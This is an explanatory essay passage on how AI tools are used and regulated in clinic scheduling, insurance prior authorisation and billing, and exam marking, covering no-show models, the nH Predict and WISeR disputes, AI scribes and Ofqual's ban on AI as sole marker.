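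Shannon Harris, a co-author, called the result a "win-win-win situation" in INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021). That is a little generous, because if the total cost hardly changes and Black patients wait less, some other patients will probably wait more, as Anna does after the swap. They might reasonably complain that they always turn up. Harris answers that Black patients often miss visits for reasons outside their control, such as transport.

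Some clinics will also be unwilling to use race in booking, even to remove a racial gap. Shanklin and colleagues argue that ignoring race preserves the disparity, and their figures support this for this clinic. The method doesn't depend on race, though. In VCU's interview *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Harris points out that a clinic can check its waiting times for any group of patients, and could balance them between men and women in the same way.

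### The no-show tool in UCSF's records

UCSF considered using a commercial model from Epic for double-booking appointments. The model showed staff a numerical estimate of each patient's risk of missing a visit. Its inputs included ethnicity, religion, body mass index and "financial class", as well as past attendance and the time of the appointment. Sara Murray, Robert Wachter and Russell Cucina, three doctors at UCSF, described the case on the blog of the journal Health Affairs in January 2020.

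UCSF's team rebuilt the model without the personal characteristics, and it performed about as well as Epic's. They still rejected double-booking. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations* explains that even a history of missed visits may come from a job that allows no time off. A patient with severe obesity might struggle to get to the clinic on time and then find someone else in the slot. Murray also thought that a doctor could rush both patients if they were booked into the same short slot.

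UCSF used the score only to help people attend, with reminders, outreach and rides. No-shows fell by an average of 9% in 12 departments compared with the year before. There was no comparison group, so the model may not have caused all of the drop.

By early 2021, Murray had told a conference that Epic had changed the model. An English NHS trust bought a "Risk of Patient No-Show" model from a US supplier, which had removed sex and ethnicity from the trust's version after concerns about bias. *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* (Laverty, McCawley and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's inputs as features of the appointment and the patient's appointment history. These inputs resemble those of UCSF's rebuilt model, which UCSF still considered unfit for double-booking.

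Flagel calls double-booking a common use of no-show predictions, and researchers continue to refine it, as in *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In the simulations reviewed there, choosing whom to double-book by prediction worked better than choosing at random. Schedules in these simulations are scored mostly on problems such as waiting, idle time and overtime, so the schedule with Dora and Emil in one slot would count as a success.

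### Calling the patient instead

Several randomised trials have tested the alternative, in which staff or a machine contact the patients whom the model expects to miss their visit.

| Trial | What high-risk patients received | Missed visits without it | Missed visits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US primary care clinic, 2016 | Phone call from a coordinator | 29.2% | 22.8% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland, 2022 | Phone call from a scheduler | 36% | 33% |
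| Penn Medicine, 2024 | Automated call as well as texts | 11.3% | 9.6% |
| University Hospital of Zurich, 2023 | Phone call from a coordinator | 22.0% | 21.9% |

MetroHealth's schedulers called patients to ask what might stop them from coming, and could offer transport or a remote appointment. Among Black patients, the no-show rate was 36% with the calls and 42% without, which narrowed the gap with other patients. Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023) reports a 36% fall for Black patients, but 36% was their no-show rate with the calls, and the relative fall was about 14%.

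*Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which covered 59,994 patients at Penn Medicine. The researchers first asked 186 people why they had missed a visit, and the most common answer, from 22%, was that they didn't know they had one. The automated call let patients confirm, cancel or reschedule. It reduced no-shows most among patients at highest risk and raised the share of completed appointments most among Black patients. The gain is under two percentage points, but because a machine makes the calls, a hospital can afford to make many of them.

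The Zurich trial found no overall effect from the calls. Only 58% of patients picked up. Those who did missed 18.4% of their scans, those who didn't missed 26.7%, and patients whom nobody tried to call missed 22.0%. The gap between the first two groups is weak evidence that the calls worked, because people who don't answer the phone are probably less likely to come anyway. The trial was also small. McMahon and colleagues designed it to detect one fewer missed scan a week from about ten calls, a fall of roughly ten percentage points, so it could easily have missed an improvement like Penn Medicine's.

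The English trust had trouble getting the calls made. In the first phase of its pilot, nine outpatient services phoned between 3% and 39% of the patients they could have called. No-shows fell significantly in three services, but all three were also running other projects to improve attendance. Laverty and colleagues watched clerks struggle with the new screens, and one kept notes on a scrap of paper. Many clerks didn't see the calls as part of their job. Managers were often unsure whether staff should phone everyone or only the high-risk patients.

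These trials mostly provide evidence for reminders rather than for prediction. Text messages to all patients also improve attendance, and Flagel notes that no study has directly compared reminders for predicted no-shows with reminders for everybody. The model may mainly save staff time by showing them whom to phone first, which is useful when a clinic has one coordinator and hundreds of bookings.

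### The same score, used two ways

In Cleveland, a patient with a high no-show score got a phone call and perhaps a ride. Under the standard scheduling method, a patient with the same score would share an appointment slot or wait behind patients who did. Which patients were worse off depended mostly on how the clinic responded to the prediction, which could be identical in both cases, including its errors and its correlation with race.

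Which prediction errors are harmful depends on how a clinic uses the predictions. In Texas, Agovi and colleagues found that Epic's model predicted about 14% fewer no-shows among Black patients than occurred. If a clinic used those scores to decide whom to double-book, some Black patients would avoid sharing a slot because of the error. If it used them to decide whom to call, some Black patients who needed a reminder wouldn't get one. A hospital that tests the model for bias therefore has to know how staff will use the score. At Mount Sinai, according to Flagel, that varies by department.

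## Insurance approval and billing

Insurance software can affect whether a patient gets treatment at all, a more serious consequence than the half-hour wait that a no-show score can cause.

US insurers require doctors to get prior authorisation for many scans, drugs and operations, both to control costs and to steer doctors towards treatments supported by good evidence. PHTI cites estimates that this cuts medical and drug spending by as much as 5%. It also takes a lot of staff time. Physicians told the American Medical Association that they each complete about 40 requests a week, according to The Hertel Report's *Prior authorization troubles persist as WISeR model faces scrutiny*. By the estimates PHTI uses, each submission costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the practice $20 to $30, so 40 requests a week cost a practice about $1,000 per doctor.

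### From the request to the appeal

Suppose a doctor wants an MRI scan for the woman with the painful knee. The request goes through these steps:

1. The practice finds out whether her insurer requires approval. Four large US insurers between them require it for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but only 3% of those codes need approval from all four.
2. Staff gather the evidence, such as the visit note and physiotherapy records, fill in the insurer's form and write a justification.
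3. The insurer checks that she is a member and that the form is complete.
4. The insurer compares the request with its medical criteria.
5. If the request clearly meets the criteria, the insurer approves it.
6. If it does not, a nurse or doctor working for the insurer reviews it and approves it, asks for more evidence or denies it.
7. After a denial, her doctor can send more evidence, argue the case with one of the insurer's doctors (a "peer-to-peer" review) or appeal.

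Both sides now use AI in this process.

| Step | AI on the doctor's side | AI on the insurer's side | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is approval needed? | Searches the insurer's rules | Answers the query | Administrative |
| 2. Preparing the request | Fills in forms, drafts the justification | None | Mostly administrative |
| 3. Checking the form | None | Looks for missing or mismatched data | Administrative |
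| 4–5. Comparing and approving | None | Sorts requests by difficulty, may approve | Evaluative |
| 6. Review | None | Gives the reviewer a summary or suggestion | Evaluative |
| 7. Appeal | Drafts the appeal | Sorts appeals | Drafting is administrative, the ruling evaluative |

Insurers initially deny about one request in ten. The best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that the US government pays to cover people on Medicare, its insurance program for people who are over 65 or disabled. Patients and doctors appeal only 12% of those plans' denials, and 82% of the appeals succeed. So out of 1,000 denials, they appeal about 120 and win about 98, and the other 880 stand unchallenged. People presumably appeal the cases they expect to win, so the 82% can't be applied to the rest. But if even one in eight of the unchallenged denials was wrong, that would be 110 uncorrected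 errors, more than the number corrected on appeal.

### Where collecting documents ends

An insurer might pay for a knee scan only after six weeks of physiotherapy without improvement. Software can do the clerical work of finding the physiotherapy record and copying out the dates, and checking that the dates cover six weeks is arithmetic. But if the last entry reads "pain somewhat better, still can't manage stairs", someone has to make an evaluative decision about whether that counts as improvement.

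The boundary therefore falls within step 4, between finding a fact and deciding whether it satisfies the rule. That decision is trivial for many requests but is most of the work for others. The woman may have stopped physiotherapy after two weeks because the exercises made her knee lock, which could be a reason to scan her sooner. A program that checks only for six weeks of attendance would find that she didn't finish the course but miss the reason.

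Clerical work done before the insurer's review can also determine whether a scan is approved. The reviewer sees only the file, so if the practice's software leaves a patient's locking knee out of the justification, even a careful reviewer who follows the rules will deny the scan.

### Faster approvals and fewer lost files

The strongest argument for automation is that much of the delay in insurance approval is administrative. Only 40% of prior authorisation transactions are automated, and most of the rest rely on phone or fax. Insurers' membership data can be out of date, and a misspelt name can hold up a request that meets all the medical criteria.

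Patients waste time when they learn too late that a treatment needs approval. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in rural Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. On one trip in February 2026, he learned that Medicare now required approval, and he had to return about a month later. Software that checked the rules when the clinic booked the appointment could have saved him a five-hour round trip.

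Some insurers are trying to finish the whole approval process while the patient is still in the room. If a doctor asks for more physiotherapy sessions than the guideline supports, the software can offer to approve the supported number at once and list the evidence needed for the rest. Optum, a UnitedHealth company, reports that a pilot for prescription drugs with the Cleveland Clinic cut denials for missing information by 68% and appeals by 88%. Those are the company's own figures, and a drug request is usually simpler than a request for surgery.

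More than 50 insurers have promised to answer at least 80% of complete electronic approval requests in real time by 2027. A federal rule requires Medicare Advantage plans and several other kinds of insurer to connect their systems to doctors' software by January 2027. These insurers must answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days.

Participants in PHTI's workshop, who were senior people from hospitals, insurers, technology companies and government, thought these measures would mainly speed up straightforward requests. That would still be a large gain, because insurers approve about nine in ten requests on the first attempt. In those cases the doctor has already chosen the treatment and the insurer ends up agreeing, so automatic approval within a minute removes the wait without changing the decision.

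### The lawsuits over nH Predict and bulk denials

The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient leaving hospital with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of rehabilitation the patient should need. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate sued in November 2023, alleging that the insurer had used the algorithm to overrule doctors.

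In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Wendell Potter (2026) explains where the widely repeated "90% error rate" comes from. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against insurers' practices, but he is careful about this number. The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, which is two out of every 1,000 whose care the insurer cut off. The outcomes of those two appeals are very little evidence about the other 998 cases, so the tool's true error rate could be far lower or nearly as high.

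UnitedHealth maintains that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff and families plan care. If so, it is a planning aid and arguably administrative. The strongest evidence against this account is an internal naviHealth target for 2023, under which staff risked discipline if they did not keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Requiring staff to match the projections in practice turned those projections into decisions. This is true even if the target applied to a caseworker's average rather than to each patient, because a caseworker who thought the projections were generally too short could not have acted on that view.

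These are still allegations. In February 2025 the federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them, but let the families pursue the claim that UnitedHealth broke a promise in its policy documents that clinical staff would make the decisions. The Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies* reports that in March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose the tool's error rates. Those rates could replace the 90% figure with a measured one, but no court had ruled by late September on whether the algorithm caused the denials. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action.

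The suit against Cigna concerns PxDx, a system that checks whether a billed procedure matches the diagnoses for which Cigna pays for it. According to the complaint, Cigna's doctors signed off on denying the mismatched claims in batches, at about one a second. The patients had already been treated, so they risked a bill rather than a missed operation. Cigna says PxDx is ordinary sorting software that speeds up payment. A federal judge in California let part of the case go forward in 2025, and Cigna was still fighting it in September 2026.

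If the allegation is true, doctors rather than the software made all of those denials. But nobody can open a patient's file in a second, so the doctors' review would have added only a signature.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, the government-run version, rarely required approval in advance. It handled fewer than 400,000 requests in 2023, while private Medicare Advantage plans handled nearly 50 million. That changed in January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. CMS plans to run the pilot for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It first listed 13 kinds of treatment that it considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain. In April it postponed two of them, including deep brain stimulation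 for Parkinson's disease, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

Private technology companies use AI to help review the approval requests. A doctor can send a request to the company directly or through Medicare's regional claims office. The doctor can also treat the patient without requesting approval, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays, and the doctor risks not being paid.

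CMS pays the companies a share of the money that Medicare saves when they turn a request down. They earn nothing for an approval. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the safeguards meant to stop them from denying too much:

- A licensed clinician must confirm every denial.
- Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense.
- The company gets one payment per patient for each kind of treatment, and loses it if a resubmission or appeal overturns the denial.
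- CMS audits the decisions and cuts the pay of companies that are inaccurate or slow.

Whether a company earns more by wrongly denying requests depends on how many doctors resubmit them. In an invented example, a company earns $50 for each denial that stands, loses 10% of that pay if its quality is poor, and spends $15 on each resubmission. Out of 1,000 requests, 150 deserve denial. A careful company denies only those and earns $7,500. A strict company also denies 100 requests that it should have approved. If doctors successfully resubmit 80 of those, the strict company earns $6,450, less than the careful one. If they successfully resubmit only 30, it earns $9,450.

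The 10% in the example is realistic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for CMS's records on the pilot and found that poor quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5% to 10%.

The same records describe a chaotic start. Letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies in early 2026 contain these complaints, as reported by Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*:

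| State | Company | CMS's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of three |
| Arizona | Zyter | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Online portal still not working weeks after an extended deadline |

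Genzeon took responsibility and reported that it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a short launch schedule and denied that its problems had affected the medical reviews. Late letters are an administrative failure, but for a patient in pain they have much the same effect as a denial. One request in EFF's records went unanswered for 83 days. A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state found that procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone.

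Companies often meet the three-day deadline with a denial that forces the doctor to apply again, according to a Senate Finance Committee background paper (2026) for a resolution to repeal the pilot. Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved. The National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) reports that reviewers in Texas approved 62% of requests at the first attempt, compared with a national average of 92% in traditional Medicare. CMS chose the WISeR treatments because it suspected waste, so it would expect a lower approval rate. The gap doesn't show how many of the denials were right or what part the AI played in them.

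The best evidence so far on the effect of Medicare's prior-authorization pilot is a study by Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University, published in JAMA in October 2026. They used health records from before and after the pilot began to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients had 15% fewer steroid injections than expected in the first six months, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments. Use of treatments outside the pilot did not change significantly (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*), so a general slowdown is an unlikely explanation. The records also include patients who aren't on Medicare, so if their care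 stayed the same, injections fell by more than 15% among Medicare patients.

Neprash and Barnett can't tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. The fall was largest in the first three months, when the backlogs were worst, and then shrank, so some of it was probably delay rather than refusal. Doctors may also have stopped requesting treatments they expected reviewers to reject, which would not appear in the denial figures.

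CMS has since started exempting doctors from the review for at least a year if they submit at least ten requests and win approval for 90% of them. The exemption began in Washington in July and should reach the other states in stages.

CMS argued that WISeR changes no medical criteria and only asks for the same documents earlier. This is the usual defence of an administrative change, but the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, rejected it in May 2026. In *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), GAO reasoned that a new procedure can affect the outcome of a claim even when the criteria stay the same, so CMS should have submitted the plan to Congress before starting. The ruling concerns how agencies make rules, but the same reasoning applies to any institution that calls a step "only administrative".

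The ruling did not stop the pilot. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up the repeal resolution. A House committee approved a ban on funding WISeR, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that kept the pilot running expires on December 11, 2026.

### What California and Texas let software do

Insurance laws in California and Texas distinguish between using AI for paperwork and using it to make medical judgements. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, AI "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do that, after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Texas's SB 815 (2025) bars the companies that review requests from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination",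 a finding that care is not medically necessary or appropriate. They may still use AI for "administrative support or fraud-detection functions". Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska also passed laws on AI in insurance reviews in 2025.

Courts have had little chance to interpret either law. A plain reading gives roughly these results:

| What the software does | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a request that meets the criteria | Allowed | Allowed |
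| Denies a request as medically unnecessary | Barred | Barred |
| Recommends a denial to a doctor, who decides | Allowed if the doctor really reviews the case | Probably barred |
| Returns a form because a page is missing | Unclear, because this delays care | Probably allowed |
| Summarises the file for the doctor who decides | Allowed | Probably allowed |

Texas has stricter rules on recommendations than California because it defines an automated system to include software that only suggests a conclusion. California requires more of the doctor, and a doctor who signed off on one decision per second would not meet its standard.

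Both laws let software approve treatment but not deny it. There is a good case for this rule, since a wrong denial withholds a treatment that the patient's own doctor wanted. But a wrong approval can also do harm, because a needless spinal injection carries risks and other people's premiums pay for it. A company can also obey a ban on AI denials by having the software approve everything. Before WISeR launched, Innovaccer told CMS that it would do this in Ohio until its product was ready.

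Software that is only allowed to approve requests still influences denials. Suppose it approves 850 of 1,000 requests and passes the other 150 to a doctor, and 50 of those 150 deserve approval. The doctor knows the software didn't approve any of them, and two in three should be denied. After a few hours of these cases, denial will feel like the normal answer. The radiologists who misread mammograms after a wrong suggestion could at least look at the image, but this doctor may have only a summary.

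Software that summarizes patient records leaves a wider gap in these laws. If a summary says that the woman with the painful knee did not complete physiotherapy but omits the reason, the doctor can consider everything in it, apply the criteria correctly and still deny the scan. In Texas, the software would probably count as administrative support because it made no recommendation. In California, a licensed doctor made the decision, as the law requires, but the law also requires considering her history, and she could argue that a summary was not enough. A regulator could narrow the gap by checking a sample of denials against the full records rather than the summaries.

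Neither law covers the most disputed cases. States have almost no power over Medicare Advantage plans, so SB 1120 would not have helped Gene Lokken even if he had lived in California. States also can't regulate health plans in which employers pay workers' medical costs directly, which cover most Americans insured through a job. Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to assess each patient's circumstances, and CMS has told them that they can't end care based on an algorithm's prediction alone.

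### One visit at two prices

AI can also change the size of a bill when nobody disputes the treatment. US doctors bill most office visits by level, from 2 to 5 for established patients who see a doctor. The level depends on either the doctor's time or the complexity of the decisions. Complexity depends on the problems the doctor dealt with, the data reviewed and the risk of the treatment, and two of the three must reach a level for the visit to count at that level.

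Suppose a man with high blood pressure and diabetes comes for a check-up. Both conditions are stable. The doctor renews the blood pressure tablets, asks about the man's sugar readings at home and decides not to change his diabetes medicine.

| | Short note | Full note |
|---|---|---|
| Problems recorded | Blood pressure, stable (low) | Blood pressure and diabetes, both stable (moderate) |
| Data reviewed | None | None |
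| Risk | Managing a prescription (moderate) | Managing a prescription (moderate) |
| Level | 3 | 4 |
| Medicare's price, roughly | $90 | $130 |
| The man's 20% share | $18 | $26 |

A doctor typing after hours might well write the short note, while an AI scribe that heard the whole conversation will probably write the full one. In this example the full note is accurate, and the practice was undercharging before. But if the doctor only remarked that the diabetes seemed fine and moved on, the diabetes doesn't count as a second problem, and a scribe that recorded the remark as a decision has wrongly added $40 to the bill. The insurer can't tell from the bill which of these visits took place.

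Several studies have found higher billing after hospitals adopted scribes, according to PHTI. At one hospital group, level 5 visits by established patients rose by 5% and level 4 visits by 7%, which brought in an average of $1,004 more per clinician each month. If each level adds about $40, that is roughly 25 visits a month billed one level higher. The $1,004 figure comes from a report on customers of the scribe company Suki, which has a reason to advertise it. It is six times the $167 a month that scribe users gained from extra visits in the study by Mass General Brigham and its partners.

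Insurers have the opposite interest, and they also report more high-level billing. Several blamed "aggressive" coding for rising costs in 2025 and early 2026, and the insurers at PHTI's workshop described an immediate jump when hospitals started using the tools. Both sides agree that charges rise, but they disagree about whether the old notes were incomplete or the new ones are padded. Billing data can't settle that, so researchers would have to compare notes with recordings, which some hospitals delete within weeks.

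### When both sides automate

Insurers have responded with their own software. Some use algorithms to find high-level bills that don't seem to fit the notes and pay them at a lower level, a practice called downcoding. Others compare each doctor with colleagues who treat similar patients. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn such policies after doctors and state regulators objected, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict AI downcoding.

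PHTI's main finding, published in April 2026, is that AI may make approvals and billing cheaper for each organisation without making them cheaper overall. In prior authorisation, participants described "bot wars", in which the two sides' programs exchange many more messages about each request. One hospital participant complained that "bots don't get tired of asking questions" and that the review queue keeps growing. Each round of submission and review costs the two sides a combined $60 to $80. If software halves that cost but doubles the number of rounds per request, the total cost stays the same and the patient waits longer. PHTI has not yet found evidence that the average cost per claim falls once the price of the software is included.

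This evidence is weaker than evidence from a trial because it comes from one private workshop, whose participants spoke on condition that nobody would be quoted by name, and from studies by others. But participants from hospitals, insurers and technology companies had little reason to play down the savings from tools they were buying or selling.

PHTI is more definite about billing, where it says AI is raising medical spending even when the new codes are accurate. In a hypothetical example, a practice bills 500 visits at level 3 and 500 at level 4, for $110,000. With an AI scribe, it bills the same 1,000 visits as 400 at level 3 and 600 at level 4, for $114,000. To keep its spending unchanged, the insurer cuts all its prices by 3.5%. The practice with the scribe again receives about $110,000. A practice without a scribe that still bills the old mix now receives about $106,000, although it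 did nothing to cause the cut. PHTI notes that hospitals without these tools tend to be smaller, rural and independent.

Participants proposed that insurers could stop requiring approval in advance and check afterwards whether the care was appropriate, or let doctors skip approval in exchange for a lower price. For billing, insurers could pay less for level 4 and 5 visits at practices whose high-level billing suddenly jumps. That would spare practices without scribes, but insurers would also pay less for visits by patients whose illnesses really were complicated and whose doctors had only just begun to record them properly.

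## Running and marking examinations

California and Texas let insurers' software approve a treatment but not refuse one. England's examinations regulator, Ofqual, is stricter about marking and does not let software decide a mark on its own, whether high or low. New Zealand lets software decide a student's result, provided a mistake is unlikely to change it.

Ofqual's rule covers about 240 organisations, which issue some 11 million certificates a year in England, according to Ofqual (2024). Four examination boards provide all the GCSEs and A levels, which most pupils take at 16 and 18.

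### From first draft to appeal

A GCSE history paper takes more than a year to produce, and many people work on it. Exam boards usually treat some steps as support and others as judgement, but nearly all of the steps can change a candidate's result.

| Step | Usually treated as | How it can change a result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the questions | Judgement | An unfair question affects every candidate |
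| Checking the paper | Support | So does a misprint that nobody notices |
| Invigilating | Support | A report of cheating can cost a candidate the whole result |
| Scanning the scripts | Support | A lost page loses its marks |
| Marking | Judgement | Directly |
| Checking the markers | Support | It determines which marks get a second look |
| Adding up | Support | A wrong total can mean a wrong grade |
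| Reviews and appeals | Both | A review can raise or lower the mark |

Checking a question paper requires knowledge of the subject as well as proofreading. In 2017 the exam board OCR set a GCSE question about Tybalt's hatred of the Capulets in *Romeo and Juliet*, although Tybalt is a Capulet. More than 14,000 students sat that paper, and Ofqual later fined the board £175,000. A spelling checker would have missed the error, but a language model that can answer questions about the play might well have caught it.

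Exam boards already separate administrative checks from evaluative ones when a school doubts a result. The school can ask for a clerical re-check, in which staff confirm that someone marked every page and that the total is right, or for a review of marking, in which an examiner decides whether the marks were reasonable. The school has to guess which one it needs before it has found a mistake.

Most of the support steps already use technology. Ofqual lists setting papers, digitising scripts, training and checking markers, and processing results. Newer software could do unexpected harm at the scanning step. Most candidates in England still write by hand, so software must turn their handwriting into text before it can mark their answers. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026, warns that language models make different transcription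 mistakes from older character-recognition programs. They may replace a word with a more likely one or correct what looks like an error. For example, if a candidate writes that the Treaty of Versailles was signed in 1918, the model might transcribe the date as 1919, and the candidate would gain a mark for a wrong answer.

### Why an assessor has to be a person

Ofqual wrote to all awarding organisations in September 2023 to tell them that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Part of the reason is that an assessor must be "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", using criteria to judge what level a learner has reached, according to the definition quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023). Software therefore can't be an assessor. The rule applies to work that a college sets and marks itself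 as well as to the big public examinations, and Ofqual (2026) has told exams officers that it also covers coursework.

Ofqual's other reason is precaution. It thinks that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marking unfair. Evidence that a program marks more accurately than examiners would weaken this reason but not the first, because even a perfect marking program would not be a person. Ofqual would have to change its definition, which it has the power to do.

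The rule also doesn't cover programs that apply marking rules set by human experts and can't go beyond them, because Ofqual doesn't count these as AI. Suppose a science question has the answer "oxygen". An examiner decides in advance whether "oxigen" and the chemical symbol will earn the mark, and the program applies that decision to 600,000 scripts, which is clerical work. A language model given the same mark scheme has to judge answers that no examiner has ruled on, such as "the gas we breathe in".

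In *Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson, a research fellow at Ofqual, argues that no current AI exercises academic judgement, because judging involves deliberation and understanding someone else's thinking. Many people will find this persuasive, but students mostly want to know whether their mark is right, and no marking trial could confirm or refute a view about what judgement is.

Williamson cites evidence from older models. In one study, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, matched expert markers on short answers without any special training. In another, GPT-4o, released in 2024, was better at predicting an essay writer's ethnicity than the essay's score. Today's models are much more capable and would probably mark better, though they could also be better at picking up a writer's ethnicity. Williamson did not set out to test any model, and concludes that each qualification needs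 its own evidence.

A more serious objection to AI marking is that the marks are hard to explain. A candidate who gets 11 out of 20 for an essay has the right to challenge the mark, and the examiner who reviews it can look for where the first marker misapplied the mark scheme. A language model will readily give reasons for the 11, but they may not describe how it arrived at the number, and it may give 13 if asked again. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) treats this as a threat to the right of appeal. But human examiners aren't very transparent either. Many leave only a few ticks and a total, and Williamson accepts that researchers don't fully understand how people mark. The main advantage of a human marker may be that an exam board can phone them to ask about a mark.

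### What candidates expect

Ofqual also gives a reason for human marking that has little to do with accuracy. Students spend years preparing for an examination on the understanding that a trained person will read their answers. Ofqual's chief regulator, writing in Tes, called this a legitimate expectation. Williamson describes a qualification as a kind of social contract, in which people agree to hand out opportunities by examination instead of by bribery or family connections.

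Williamson cites Paul Newton's argument that the public forgives random error more readily than bias, because random error favours nobody in particular. This helps to explain why people might accept a less accurate marker over a more accurate one. Suppose that human markers give the wrong grade to 10 candidates in 100, scattered at random, while a program gets only 5 in 100 wrong, but most of those 5 are children who learned English late. The program would probably cause a scandal, even though it makes half as many errors.

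In 2020, when the pandemic closed schools, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical algorithm to adjust the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. It lowered nearly 40% of them, and the government abandoned the results within days. The algorithm did not mark scripts, because no exams had been sat, but anyone proposing automated marking in England has to deal with people's memory of it.

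Critics of Ofqual's position can fairly say that human marking isn't random in the sense that position requires. A harsh examiner marks a whole batch of scripts harshly, and people mark differently when they are tired. This is the main argument of *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, a professional body for people who work on digital assessment. The association points out that double marking and moderation exist only because human marking is inconsistent. It thinks today's marking should be compared with marking that uses AI within the same system of checks.

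The association's best example is a project in which AI reached more than 91% agreement with moderated benchmark marks over tens of thousands of answers. The software sent answers to people when its confidence was low. On 30,000 answers, that rate would leave about 2,700 disagreements, and it matters a great deal whether people then looked at most of them. The figure is also hard to judge without knowing how often two examiners agree on the same questions, because 91% would be poor for one-word answers but remarkable for essays marked out of 30. Some of the association's members sell this software, which is a reason to want the missing numbers, but the association's point about human markers doesn't depend on them.

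Williamson raises two longer-term worries about AI marking that accuracy figures would not resolve. Most examiners are practising teachers who mark in the summer and take what they learn back to the classroom, so if software did the marking, fewer people would know how to tell when it was wrong. A program trained on marks from 2026 would also still apply that year's standards years later, when teachers and examiners might value a different kind of answer.

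### Software that checks the markers

Ofqual is much keener on using AI to check human markers. Exam boards now check them mainly by sampling. Before marking begins, examiners practise on scripts that senior examiners have already marked. During marking, the board mixes more of these scripts into each examiner's queue and stops anyone whose marks differ too much from the agreed ones. But boards don't have the time or money to mark everything twice, so for most scripts the first mark is final unless the school complains.

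Software could give every script a second mark without changing the first. If the two marks are far apart, a senior examiner reads the script. In an invented example, examiners mark 100,000 essays and get 5% of them seriously wrong, which is 5,000 essays. The software also gets 5% seriously wrong, and its mistakes have nothing to do with theirs:

- On 4,750 essays the examiner is wrong and the software is right.
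- On another 4,750 the software is wrong and the examiner is right.
- On 250 both are wrong, and if they are wrong in the same direction nobody notices.

Senior examiners re-read about 9,500 essays and can correct 95% of the serious errors. Marking every essay twice would have taken 100,000 extra readings. The software is no better at marking than the people it checks, but the check works because the software and the markers make mistakes on different essays.

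Software used to check examiners' marks will miss a mistake if it makes the same one. Developers often train marking software on human marks, so it learns the markers' habits along with their skill. If examiners tend to undervalue eccentric but clever answers, a program trained on their marks will probably do so too, and the two marks will agree. Suppose examiners mark 5,000 essays wrongly and the software repeats the mistake on 40% of them. The check then finds 3,000 of the errors, but the board may believe it has found nearly all of them.

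Williamson prefers the software and the examiner to mark separately, because an examiner who sees the software's mark first may be influenced by it, much as doctors let errors through in AI-drafted replies to patients. For the same reason, it would make sense for the senior examiner to read a disputed essay before seeing either mark. Having AI mark everything and a person review every mark is the least efficient of the designs Williamson compares, since it saves no work and encourages the reviewer to approve marks without checking them properly. It would, however, teach researchers a lot about where the software makes mistakes.

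A board could also use disagreements between examiners and the software to check the examiners instead of the scripts. If one examiner repeatedly marks essays three marks lower than the software does, and colleagues don't, that examiner has probably become harsh and needs retraining. A single disagreement is weak evidence of harshness. Using the software this way is less risky for candidates because a person still sets every mark, and it addresses the unfairness of marks depending on which examiner gets a script.

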